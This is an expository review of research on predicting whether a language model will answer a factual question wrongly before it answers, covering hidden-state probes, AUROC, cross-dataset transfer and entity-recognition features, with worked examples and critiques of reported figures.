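# Predicting language model hallucinations from the question alone, across datasets

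## What it means to predict a hallucination from the question

Language models sometimes give fluent but false answers to factual questions, which researchers call hallucinations. Most detection methods inspect an answer after the model has written it. A smaller group estimates the risk before the model answers, using either the question alone or the model's internal state after it has read the question. Researchers don't yet know whether an estimator that works on one set of questions will work on another.

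Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, ask six open language models questions such as "In which country is the city of Hungerford located?" Three solved examples (Barcelona, London, Beijing) come first to show the expected format. When the model has read to the last token of the question, the researchers copy its hidden state at that token, a long list of numbers, and a detector turns the list into a single score. The model then writes an answer, which a program compares with the reference answer, United Kingdom. "Ireland" would count as an error. Training the detector requires repeating this process many times, because it learns from graded answers. Once trained, it can score a question before the model answers.

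The grade here is "right" or "wrong", and most of these studies use "hallucination" to mean a wrong answer. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) uses this definition and keeps to questions that test whether a model has stored a particular fact. Other definitions are broader. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) includes logical contradictions and ungrounded fabrications. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) separates factuality hallucinations, which conflict with world knowledge, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the material the user supplied. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates unfaithfulness with an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary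 claiming that the regulator rejected it. A summary can also be faithful to its article but factually wrong, if the article is mistaken. The Hungerford question comes with no article, so an answer to it can only be checked for factual error.

Whether an answer counts as wrong depends on how it is graded. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) accepts a trivia answer if the reference string matches part of it. *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) covers translation and summarisation as well as questions, and combines three automatic measures of overlap, logical consistency and faithfulness, so its definition of hallucination includes more than factual errors.

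### Hidden states, layers and probes

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes it using information from earlier tokens. A layer's output vector at a given token is a hidden state, which many papers call an activation. At the last token of the question, the hidden state can include information from every word of the question. In Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), a hidden state consists of 4,096 numbers. The closely related Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so a researcher can choose from 32 vectors at that last token.

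A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states while leaving the model itself unchanged. The one in *No Answer Needed* requires little more than averaging. Take the hidden states for all the questions the model answered correctly and average them to get μ_true; do the same for the questions it got wrong to get μ_false. The difference, w = μ_true − μ_false, is a direction pointing from typical failure to typical success. If μ is the midpoint between the two averages, a new hidden state h receives

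score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

which measures how far h lies from the midpoint along that direction. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with μ_true = (3, 1) and μ_false = (1, 1). Then w = (2, 0) and μ = (2, 1), and a new question at (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, slightly on the side of success. The second number makes no difference, however large it is, because the two averages agree on it.

Other probes learn their weights by trial and correction. Mrykhin and Malykh's baseline computes σ(w · h), where logistic regression chooses w and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. *HALP* (2026), which covers models that take both images and text, uses a small three-layer neural network. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues deliberately kept their probe simple. If a single direction separates future successes from future failures, the hidden state already contains the information in a simple form, whereas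 a powerful classifier might be computing much of that information itself.

### What a detector can use before the answer

A question-only detector uses no part of the answer; some papers call it input-based or pre-generation. Probes are one type, and another type works from the wording of the question. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) defines an assessor as an external model that predicts a system's success on individual items without running the system. *PredictaBoard* (2025) builds assessors on text embeddings, which are numerical summaries of wording, and gives them no access to hidden states. An assessor learns from one model's graded answers, so it can learn that this model does badly on questions about Olympic medals, but it cannot check whether the model has stored who won the team gymnastics in 1948.

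A researcher can also ask the model directly whether it can answer a question. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues prompt each model to give its confidence, as a percentage, that it can answer correctly. Ji and colleagues ask for a yes or no and tell the model not to address the content of the question.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced an early and influential method that falls between a probe and a stated confidence. They added an extra output to Anthropic's models and trained it to give P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, without seeing a proposed answer. The paper also studies P(True), the probability a model assigns to an answer it has already proposed being correct. The two are easy to confuse. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target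 Attention Probing*, describe the 2022 approach as conditioned on a proposed answer, which fits P(True) but not P(IK).

It is harder to determine what a hidden state adds beyond the question's wording. Seo and colleagues divide the information in a hidden state into two kinds. Question-side information is whatever one could know without knowing the model, such as the topic or whether the question offers a choice of answers. Model-side information depends on the particular model, above all on whether it has stored the fact. The hidden state for the Hungerford question presumably encodes that someone wants the country of a town, and it may also carry some trace of whether this model links Hungerford to Britain. A probe can use either kind. Kadavath and colleagues had already acknowledged in a footnote that their classifier might have learned to judge how difficult a question is for anyone,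 rather than whether this particular model has the answer. Most of the argument over whether detectors work on new data is about how much of each kind a probe has picked up.

### What a detector can use once there is an answer

Output-based detectors also draw on the generated text, its token probabilities, or the hidden states that arise while the model writes.

Token probabilities take the least computation of these measures. A model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and a low average may reflect either doubt about the answer or a choice between wordings. For example, "UK", "Britain" and "United Kingdom" all answer the Hungerford question, but they split the probability between them. Mrykhin and Malykh call this an inherent limit of such measures.

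Semantic entropy measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. It groups the answers by meaning and computes −Σ p log p over the groups, where p is each group's share of the probability. Ten answers that all agree give 0, and an even split between two meanings gives log 2, about 0.69. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* gives the example of a model that, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, sometimes names the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. The method targets what the paper calls confabulations, errors that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. It misses a misconception that the model repeats every time, because the entropy is then 0.

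A probe can also read a hidden state from the answer. Researchers can train the same kind of probe on the question and on the answer, which makes the comparison unusually clean. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains probes at the last token of the input (the "token before generating") and at the second-last token of the finished answer. These probes predict semantic entropy rather than correctness directly. Mrykhin and Malykh use the same two positions but train their probes to predict correctness.

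Seeing the answer should make hallucinations easier to predict, so the reason to predict them from the question alone must be practical. A system that predicts a hallucination before it starts answering can abstain, retrieve documents or pass the question to a stronger model without generating an answer it will discard.

### The task in symbols

Let x be a question, M a model and M(x) its answer. The label y is 1 if M(x) is wrong and 0 if it is right. A question-only detector is a function f that takes x, or the hidden state h(x), and returns a risk score that should be high when y is 1. An output-based detector may also use M(x). Some detectors instead score the chance that the answer is right, as in the formula above, and reversing the sign of that score gives a risk score.

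The label hides a complication. Many systems draw each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Miftakhova and Zaytsev therefore define the target as a probability,

p*(x) = Σ_a P(a | x) · 1[a is wrong],

the total probability that the model gives to wrong answers. Imagine that the correct answer has probability 0.3 and that seven wrong ones have 0.1 each. A model that always picks its likeliest answer gets the question right, and y is 0, yet the risk under sampling is 0.7. Miftakhova and Zaytsev estimate p* as the share of wrong answers among ten samples. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoid the issue by switching the randomness off.

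Most of these studies report the quality of a detector as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Here are five invented scores:

| Question | Risk score | Answer turned out |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | wrong |
| B | 0.6 | right |
| C | 0.4 | wrong |
| D | 0.3 | right |
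| E | 0.2 | right |

Pairing each of the two wrong answers (A and C) with each of the three right ones (B, D and E) gives six pairs. A ranks above B, D and E, while C ranks above D and E but below B. Five of the six pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie counts as half a correct pair. A perfect ranking gives 1, chance gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that right answers tend to rank above wrong ones.

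AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score in the table leaves the AUROC at 0.83, but an alarm set to go off at 0.5, which used to flag A and B, would now flag nothing. AUROC therefore doesn't show where to set the alarm. It also doesn't measure calibration, which is whether questions with a score of 0.7 turn out wrong about 70% of the time. AUROC is more useful than accuracy when errors are very common or very rare. If a model gets 90% of a dataset wrong, a detector that always predicts failure is 90% accurate, but its AUROC is 0.5. Ji and colleagues report accuracy and F1 (which combines precision with the share of cases found), so their numbers are not comparable with an AUROC.

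### Four tests that papers often run together

An AUROC also means little until one knows how the test questions differ from the training questions.

The easiest test is a random split of one dataset into training and test questions. Suppose half the questions are about Olympic medals, where the model gets 80% wrong, and half are about cities, where it gets 20% wrong. These error rates are called base rates. A detector that only recognises the topic, scoring every medal question 1 and every city question 0, reaches an AUROC of 0.80 on the full dataset but does no better than chance within either topic. Topic is a shortcut here, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but may not predict it elsewhere.

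Splitting a dataset by topic removes that cue, for example by training on its history and geography questions and testing on its science questions. The question style and grading stay the same, so a predictor can still use the form of the question as a shortcut. For example, it can use whether a question is yes-or-no, because guessing alone gets half of those right on any topic.

A held-out dataset differs more from the training data. The detector has trained on none of its examples, and ideally the detector's designers have not used it to choose a layer or threshold either. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues choose the layer and train the probe on TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, then test on separate sets about cities, birth years and Olympic medals. The source, phrasing and base rate are new, but the task is still to recall a fact. A held-out task requires the model to do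 something different. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also test their probe on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, and Ji and colleagues train a probe on question answering and test it on translation.

Papers call both of these tests out-of-distribution, and the term "domain" is no more precise. *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) effectively treats each dataset as one domain, and its six datasets range from trivia to mathematics.

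Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains a predictor on all but one of several datasets, tests it on the one left out, and repeats until each has been left out once. Mrykhin and Malykh do this with TriviaQA, GSM8K and MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. Because the three differ in both task and source, we cannot tell which difference caused a poor result. Deng and colleagues instead train on each dataset in turn and test on the other five, which is much more demanding because the predictor learns from only one dataset.

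Most of the evidence comes from short factual questions put to open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, and researchers interpret it in three ways. The most optimistic think a model's hidden state carries a general sign of coming error, so a probe trained on trivia should also work on questions from very different sources. More cautious researchers think the signal is specific to a kind of task, so a probe trained on factual recall is of little use for arithmetic or translation. Sceptics think much of the apparent success comes from relying on the topic and form of the question, and that it will fade wherever those no longer predict error.

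## The case that the signal carries over to new datasets

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested the optimists' view on six open models with the averaging probe described earlier, and their results are the main evidence for a general signal. A second group found similar transfer with a much larger detector. Research on how models recognise names suggests why the signal might transfer, but also why it might not transfer very far.

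### From trivia to towns, medals and sums

The training questions come from a 60,000-question subset of TriviaQA, which covers many topics and so makes it harder for a probe to rely on any one of them. The researchers found no existing test dataset that combined free-form answers, a narrow subject and automatic grading, so they built three from public tables: 10,000 questions asking which country a city is in, 16,000 asking for a notable person's birth year ("What year was Thabo Mbeki (politician from South Africa) born?") and 9,000 asking which country won a given Olympic event. They also wrote 6,000 simple arithmetic problems, such as 5 plus 2, and added GSM8K, whose word problems take several steps. They avoided multiple choice because lucky guesses would make right and wrong answers harder to tell apart.

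Five of the six models have 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the sixth, Llama 3.3, has 70 billion. For each model, the researchers set aside 10,000 trivia questions to choose a layer. They trained a probe at every second layer (every fourth in the two largest models) and compared the probes' AUROCs. Early layers did poorly, and scores levelled off around the middle layers. The best layer was 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, 22 of 28 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 44 of 64 in DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B, but 76 of 80 in the 70B model.

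With the layer fixed, they computed the direction w on four fifths of the remaining trivia questions. They tested it on the other fifth and on a fifth of each of the other datasets. They repeated this until every fifth had been used for testing, then averaged the results.

The probe had two baselines. One was an assessor, here a logistic regression trained on the same graded trivia answers as the probe. Its inputs were the 3,072 numbers that an OpenAI embedding model computes from the question's text. The other was the language model's stated confidence, which needs no training.

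The table gives the probe's AUROC on each dataset, with its margin over the better baseline for that dataset in brackets. A negative margin means the probe scored lower.

| Model | TriviaQA | Cities | Birth years | Medals | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 (+0.067) | 0.880 (+0.186) | 0.708 (+0.114) | 0.770 (+0.105) | 0.835 (−0.078) | 0.499 (−0.099) |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 0.735 (−0.055) | 0.879 (+0.216) | 0.825 (+0.116) | 0.638 (+0.037) | 0.847 (+0.348) | 0.552 (−0.024) |
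| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 (−0.048) | 0.732 (+0.069) | 0.722 (+0.092) | 0.680 (+0.057) | 0.858 (+0.235) | 0.534 (−0.024) |
| Ministral 8B | 0.734 (−0.055) | 0.840 (+0.158) | 0.680 (+0.057) | 0.670 (+0.044) | 0.844 (+0.344) | 0.578 (−0.020) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.796 (−0.050) | 0.880 (+0.170) | 0.760 (+0.087) | 0.645 (+0.007) | 0.782 (+0.165) | 0.579 (+0.020) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 (−0.049) | 0.842 (+0.084) | 0.800 (+0.077) | 0.586 (−0.036) | 0.837 (+0.320) | 0.601 (+0.017) |

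The trivia direction beats both baselines for every model on cities and birth years, which is good evidence of transfer. The results on medals are less clear. The probe wins for five models, but Mistral's margin of 0.007 is too small to mean anything, and the assessor is better for Qwen (0.622 against 0.586). On arithmetic, the probe is far ahead for five models, but asking for a percentage works better for the 70B model (0.913 against 0.835).

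These margins differ from the ones Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues give in their text. For example, they report a gain of 10 to 22 points on birth years, but the gain in their table is about 6 to 12. They also describe the probe as the strongest method on medals without noting the exception. The general pattern still holds with the table's figures, but the gains are smaller than those reported in the text.

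On trivia, the assessor does better than the probe for five of the six models. A second assessor, built from decision trees, beats the probe on trivia for all six, with AUROCs from 0.834 to 0.898, but does worse than the first assessor on nearly all the other datasets. Sceptics use this reversal in their argument about shortcuts.

For five of the six models in the table, the probe's AUROC is higher on city questions, which it has never seen, than on trivia, where it was trained. AUROC depends on how easy a dataset is to rank as well as on how good the detector is. City questions all share one sentence pattern and range from capitals to small towns, so a rough signal may be enough to sort them. TriviaQA mixes many kinds of question, and more things can go wrong. An AUROC of 0.88 on cities therefore doesn't mean that the signal is stronger there.

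Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also suggest that larger models carry a stronger signal. The 70B model scores best on trivia and medals and ties for first on cities, but it ranks fifth of six on birth years and last on GSM8K. A single model of that size also cannot establish a trend.

### Where the trivia direction fails

On GSM8K the probe scores between 0.499 and 0.601, which is chance or a little above it, and neither baseline exceeds 0.598. The probe stays near chance however many trivia questions are used to find its direction. Choosing the layer by its GSM8K results raises the best score only to 0.678, even though this gives the probe an unfair advantage.

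The hidden state contains some information about whether the model will make an error on GSM8K problems. A direction trained on GSM8K classifies 65% to 67% of the dataset's test questions correctly, compared with 50% for the trivia direction, so the trivia direction is apparently the wrong one for this dataset.

The researchers gave the models three solved examples that show only a final number in a box, with no working, which pushes the model to answer at once. The models got between 10.7% and 44.3% of the problems right. The failure is therefore in predicting which word problems a model can solve without writing out any steps, which is not how people normally use models for mathematics.

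A second weakness is that the cutoff for turning scores into yes-or-no predictions, which the researchers set using only the training data, can fail on a new dataset even where the ranking transfers well. For Ministral on cities, the trivia direction has an AUROC of 0.840, but its accuracy with the trivia cutoff is 0.500. A direction and cutoff trained on cities reach an accuracy of 0.774. For the 70B model on medals, the AUROC is 0.770 and the accuracy is 0.553. The accuracy measure seems to give right and wrong answers equal weight, because it is almost exactly 0.500 for all six models on GSM8K even though they answer most of those questions wrong.

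The formula for the score suggests how this can happen. Suppose the wording of city questions shifts all their hidden states by the same vector c relative to trivia. Each score then changes by c · w / ‖w‖. The order of the questions and the AUROC stay the same, but every question may now fall on one side of the cutoff. In that case, the probe can still rank the questions, but it can't flag the likely hallucinations among them until someone resets the cutoff using graded answers from the new dataset.

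### One direction or several

The probe performs robustly when trained on only about 160 graded trivia questions, and with 2,560 it matches the result from the full training set of 48,540. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as evidence that correctness corresponds to a single direction in the hidden state, because a more complicated signal would presumably take more examples to learn. Probes on larger models needed fewer examples.

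If there were one such direction, though, training on any dataset should find roughly the same one. The researchers trained on each dataset in turn and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting directions, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The directions from the small datasets were mostly at right angles to one another. The main exceptions were the directions for cities and birth years, which were similar to each other and also closer to the trivia direction. Directions from the small datasets transferred well to other datasets only some of the time. The researchers conclude that on some datasets the probe picks up dataset-specific cues that happen to correlate with correctness there.

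The low similarity between directions is some evidence against a shared correctness signal, but it doesn't rule one out. Suppose the direction from dataset A is g + a and the one from dataset B is g + b, where g is the shared signal and a and b are specific to each dataset. If the three parts are at right angles to each other and a and b are each three times as long as g, the cosine similarity is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, so the two directions look almost unrelated even though both contain g. A dataset with many topics would tend to average out the specific parts, which would explain why the trivia direction transfers best. The 70B model transferred well across more pairs of datasets than the other models did, perhaps because its shared part is larger. This arithmetic doesn't show that g exists.

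Some models answered "I don't know" although the prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format. The corresponding questions lie at the low end of the direction, below those that the models attempted and got wrong, so Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the direction could also be read as one of confidence. However, they counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when they computed the direction, so abstentions helped to define its low end. The AUROCs also partly measure how well the probe predicts abstentions, which aren't hallucinations, and the paper gives no AUROC with those answers left out.

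Among the birth years that Mistral 7B gets right, those of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein score highest. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers is for A. A. Milne, whose birth year the model gives as 1892 instead of 1882. Some correct answers score very low, such as the birth year of the British actor Jim Carter. The ranking seems to depend a lot on how famous the person is.

### A larger detector, tested on four question sets

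*DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared as HALT, replaces the single direction with a small neural network of roughly 4 to 30 million parameters. The default version of the detector reads only the question, using the hidden states of all its tokens at one layer. A second version also reads the answer's tokens. The paper's headline result, the best AUROC in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, comes from the second version. The question-only version beats the competing methods in 8 of the 12, according to the paper's table.

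The four datasets are TriviaQA, NQ-Open (real Google queries with answers from Wikipedia), WebQuestions (questions about named entities, collected from Google's search suggestions) and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 professional and academic subjects. GPT-4o graded each answer by comparing it with the reference answer.

Bhatnagar and colleagues tested transfer by training the detector on one dataset at a time and testing it on the others, using Qwen 2.5 7B. Most of the question-only AUROCs on held-out datasets fall between 0.72 and 0.88. With the answer included, the range is 0.75 to 0.93. When trained and tested on the same dataset, the question-only detector scores between 0.82 and 0.87 on this model, with the best layer chosen each time. The bottom of the held-out range is therefore at least 0.10 below the same-dataset scores, while the top shows no visible drop.

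They fixed the layer at 19 for all of these tests, since tuning it on the target dataset would undermine a test of transfer. This is the right precaution, but their sweep over layers on WebQuestions peaks around layer 20 for the same model, so the choice may not have been fully independent of the test data. They also trained one detector on all four datasets together and found that it performed well on each, but it had already seen examples from every test dataset, so its scores don't measure transfer.

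Bhatnagar and colleagues conclude that the features are "dataset-agnostic", which is a stronger claim than four datasets can support. Three of the four consist of similar short factual questions. MMLU-Pro differs most, because it is multiple-choice and often requires several steps of reasoning, and the word "most" leaves room for weak transfer in some pairs that include it. They did not test mathematical word problems, where the simpler probe failed. They also did not compare their results with an assessor's, so the wording of the questions could account for some of the transfer.

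The results agree with the earlier ones on where the signal is strongest. AUROC peaks around layer 20 of 28 in Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 14 of 32 in Llama 2 7B and layers 18 to 20 of 26 in Gemma 3 4B. The researchers' explanation is that a model computes something like confidence in earlier layers, and the last layers discard it because it isn't needed to choose the next token.

The two papers agree less about model size. AUROC hardly changes across Qwen 2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Bhatnagar and colleagues nonetheless argue that larger models suit their method better, because AURAC improves with size. AURAC is the average accuracy on the questions that remain as one rejects more and more of the riskiest. But rejecting questions at random gives an AURAC equal to the model's ordinary accuracy, so a more accurate model scores higher even if the detector is no better at ranking questions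 by risk.

### Recognising the name in the question

Transfer between datasets would be easier to believe if a known process inside the model could produce it. The best candidate is the model's recognition of the entity a question names, such as a person, place or work.

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for signs of such recognition in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. They collected basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked each model for facts about them, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the rest.

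To find out how the hidden states differed, they used sparse autoencoders. These are networks that rewrite a hidden state x as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σ_j a_j d_j

Here d_j is a direction, a_j measures how strongly it is present, b is a constant, and training keeps most of the a_j at zero. Researchers call each entry in the dictionary a feature (or latent), and they hope it corresponds to something a person can name. The autoencoders had already been trained on general text, without labels for which entities a model knows.

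Ferrando and colleagues scored each feature by how often it was active on unknown entities minus how often it was active on known ones. A feature that is active on 90% of unknown players and 10% of known ones would score 0.8. They reversed the subtraction to find features for known entities. They scored features separately for players, films, cities and songs, then chose the feature whose lowest score across the four was highest, which rules out features that work only for players.

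In Gemma 2 2B, the separation was best from around layer 9, in the middle of the model. The top-scoring "known" feature is active on LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", while the top-scoring "unknown" feature is active on an invented player called Wilson Brown, *20 Angry Men* and "Turquoise Submarine". The selection rule favours features that work across all four types, which partly explains why the chosen features do. The researchers therefore also tested 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended, and found that the "unknown" features were active more often and the "known" ones less often.

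A feature can track unfamiliar names without having any effect on what the model does. To test for an effect, the researchers changed the hidden state directly, adding a multiple of the feature's direction at the entity's last token and the tokens that close the user's message:

x_new = x + α d

They then counted how often the chat version of Gemma 2 2B declined to answer 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the "unknown" direction raised the refusal rate to almost 100% for every type of entity, and could make the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals slightly, and led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom the unaltered model declined to discuss. When the researchers edited the model's weights so that no part of it could write along the "unknown" direction, refusals fell sharply. They included random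 features as a control. The pattern was similar but weaker in the 9B model and in Llama.

They also traced part of how the features act. When a model recalls a fact, certain attention heads (components that copy information from one token to another) move attributes from the entity's name to the end of the question, where the answer begins. These heads attend more to known entities than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" direction reduces that attention even for a known entity, and adding the "known" direction raises it. The feature thus seems to help determine whether the model looks up stored facts. If so, it should matter for any question that asks for a fact about a named entity, whichever dataset the question comes from.

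The same paper includes a small question-only detector. Using a chat model, Gemma 2B, the researchers removed the questions it refused to answer and searched for a feature that separated upcoming errors from correct answers at the last token before the answer. The best one reached an AUROC of 0.732 on films, cities and songs. Players are missing from this result because the model refused almost all questions about them. A single feature that nobody trained to predict errors therefore does fairly well, even without the refused questions. On ordinary text, it is active in phrases about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

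### Estimating what a model knows from a name alone

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, predict accuracy without using the question. Their probe, KEEN, takes as input only the model's hidden states for an entity's name in the sentence "This document describes [name]", and predicts what share of questions about that entity the model will answer correctly. It averages normalised hidden states from three layers about three quarters of the way through the model into a vector z, then computes σ(θ · z) with learned weights θ.

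The predictor was trained and tested on 3,472 entities, with about five questions each and no entity in both the training and test sets. Across six models with up to 13 billion parameters, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was between 0.58 and 0.68 (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none). An entity's popularity, measured by views of its Wikipedia page, had a correlation of only 0.25 to 0.32 with actual accuracy.

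KEEN also transfers to a different kind of output. Gottesman and Geva used the probe trained on short questions, without retraining it, to predict how much of a generated biography would be accurate. They measured accuracy with FActScore, a separate method that splits each biography into claims and checks them against Wikipedia. The predictions correlated with the FActScore results at 0.60 to 0.62 for the two models tested, compared with 0.66 to 0.77 for probes trained on biographies. Only one entity appeared in both the question training set and the biographies. Writing a paragraph is quite different from giving a one-word answer, so this is some of the best evidence that a signal of stored knowledge can carry over to a new format.

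The researchers tested this more directly by training Llama 2 7B further on Wikipedia paragraphs about one of 20 chosen subjects. On average, its accuracy on that subject rose by 0.16 and the KEEN score rose by 0.18. Because the wording of the name stayed the same, the score must reflect information in the model.

### Familiarity and correctness

The transfer results may show only that the probe detects familiar names. The datasets on which the trivia direction works best are mostly questions about named entities. In the cities dataset, only the name of the city changes from one question to the next. If Hungerford appears often enough in the training data for a model to recognise the name, the model has probably also learned which country it is in. A probe could therefore rank those questions well by measuring how familiar the name is, without detecting whether the coming answer is right.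 The birth-year questions have almost the same structure, except that they also give the person's occupation and country.

Several results fit this account. The trivia direction does worse on medals for most models, and a medal question combines a sport, an event and a year, each of which may be familiar even if the winner isn't. The direction fails on GSM8K, where the names belong to invented people like Natalia and don't affect the answer. The error about A. A. Milne also fits, since he is a familiar author with an unfamiliar birth year.

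Gottesman and Geva acknowledge that KEEN can't predict which questions about an entity a model will get wrong. Their probe might estimate that a model will be 55% accurate about Napoleon, but it can't tell that the model is unable to name the military academy he attended. In one of their examples, Pythia 12B answers eight of 12 questions about George Washington correctly, but all 12 questions get the same score. The method also can't score questions that have no entity, such as how exercise influences mental health.

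Their experiment with further training shows even more plainly that KEEN can measure what a model has stored without predicting what it will answer. Training Llama 2 on one subject made it worse at answering questions about others. The researchers picked out 85 entities from those other subjects for which average accuracy had dropped from 0.50 to 0.24 while KEEN scores barely changed, from 0.46 to 0.49. When they copied the hidden states for each entity's name from a middle layer to a point near the end of the model, skipping the layers in between, accuracy returned almost to its old level. The facts were still in the hidden states, but the later layers no longer turned them into correct answers.

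Familiarity in this sense differs from a shortcut based on the question's topic or form. Two models can differ in which names they recognise, and Ferrando and colleagues showed that this recognition affects what a model does. Familiarity may also be more than public fame, because page views predicted accuracy poorly in KEEN's tests. That evidence depends partly on how popularity is measured. When Gottesman and Geva used the logarithm of popularity, its correlation with the accuracy of Vicuna 13B's biographies rose to 0.65, almost the same as KEEN's 0.66, though KEEN kept its lead on the other models and tasks.

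The arithmetic results are the hardest to explain as name recognition. "What is 5 plus 2?" contains no entity, yet the trivia direction reaches AUROCs of 0.782 to 0.858 on such sums. In the 70B model, it reaches 0.979 with the layer that works best on arithmetic (32) instead of the one chosen on trivia (76). The direction must reflect something broader than name recognition, but that could be the general difficulty of the question rather than whether the model will answer correctly. The example prompts range from additions to 531 times 955, which is hard for almost any model that answers without working through the steps, so difficulty could produce the same ranking.

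One could separate familiarity from correctness by asking several questions about each of many people, where the model knows some facts about each person but not others, and computing the AUROC separately for each person. A detector that measures only familiarity would score about 0.5, like the topic detector in the earlier example of medals and cities, even if it scored well on the whole set. KEEN would score exactly 0.5, since it gives every question about a person the same score. The other detectors take the whole question as input, so they could in principle do better, but none of the four papers reports this comparison.

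## The case that the signal holds only within one kind of task

On the more cautious view, a model has several signals of coming failure, each specific to one kind of task. A probe trained on trivia would learn the signal for failed recall, which may be unrelated to the signal for a failed translation. The trivia direction's failure on GSM8K fits this view, but a single dataset can't establish it.

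### Fifteen kinds of task

Ji and colleagues ran an early and unusually broad test. They took 15 kinds of text generation from a public collection called Super-Natural Instructions, with over 700 datasets in total, and had Llama 2 7B respond to the queries. Translation accounts for 394 of the datasets and question answering for 207, while number conversion has only two. Their detector takes the hidden state x at the query's last token and computes

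down(up(x) × SiLU(gate(x)))

where up, gate and down are linear layers and SiLU is a smooth function that damps negative inputs. The detector is small compared with Llama 2, but its first two layers alone hold about 90 million weights. It therefore has far more room than a single direction to learn cues that work for only one task.

The researchers labelled the responses automatically, using three measures that had to agree. Rouge-L measures word overlap with the reference answer, QuestEval uses question answering to assess faithfulness, and a natural language inference model tests whether the response follows from the reference or the context. They labelled a response faithful if it passed the inference test and both of its other scores were above their medians, and hallucinated if it failed the test and both scores were below. They left all other responses unlabelled.

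Requiring agreement makes the labels cleaner, but it also removes hard cases. A correct answer in unusual wording may follow from the reference but have a low overlap score, so it drops out. Many half-right answers probably drop out too. The remaining clear successes and clear failures are easier to sort than the full range of responses a detector would have to handle in use.

The detector averages 84.32% accuracy on the kinds of task it was trained on. The table shows results for two of these tasks on new data. ANAH is a separate question-answering dataset with hallucinations already marked.

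| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Question answering, as in training | 82.55 | 82.37 |
| Question answering | Unseen question answering | 73.32 | 64.79 |
| Question answering | ANAH | 78.83 | 78.56 |
| Question answering | Translation | 65.10 | 51.34 |
| Translation | Translation, as in training | 76.90 | 76.90 |
| Translation | Unseen translation | 73.81 | 74.03 |
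| Translation | Question answering | 37.50 | 20.45 |

Ji and colleagues conclude that hidden states share features within a task but not across tasks. However, "question answering" here is a loose category that includes questions with and without a passage, multiple-choice exams and arithmetic word problems, some of them in languages other than English.

### What an accuracy of 37.5% means

Accuracy can fall below 50% even when the ranking is good, because it also depends on the cutoff and the base rate. If 62.5% of the answers in a test set are wrong and every score falls on the side of the cutoff that predicts a right answer, accuracy is 37.5%. An accuracy below 50% therefore doesn't by itself show that the signs of failure in translation mean the opposite in question answering.

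The F1 scores suggest that something like this happened. Suppose a detector gives every query the same label and is correct for a share p of them. For that label, its precision is p and it finds every case, so F1 is 2p/(1 + p). For the other label, F1 is 0. A common way to combine the two is to weight each label by its share of the data, which gives

F1 = 2p² / (1 + p).

With p = 0.3750 the result is 20.45%, and with p = 0.6510 it is 51.34%. These are the two cross-task scores in the table. The paper doesn't specify how it averages F1, but two matches to the second decimal place are unlikely to be a coincidence.

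The detector trained on question answering therefore seems to have given every translation query the same label, and the one trained on translation seems to have done the same with every question. If so, 65.10% and 37.50% are the shares of those labels in the two test sets, not evidence that the signal partly transfers in one direction and reverses in the other. The results also don't show that the ranking was lost, because a ranking can be good even when the cutoff is bad, as happened with Ministral on city questions.

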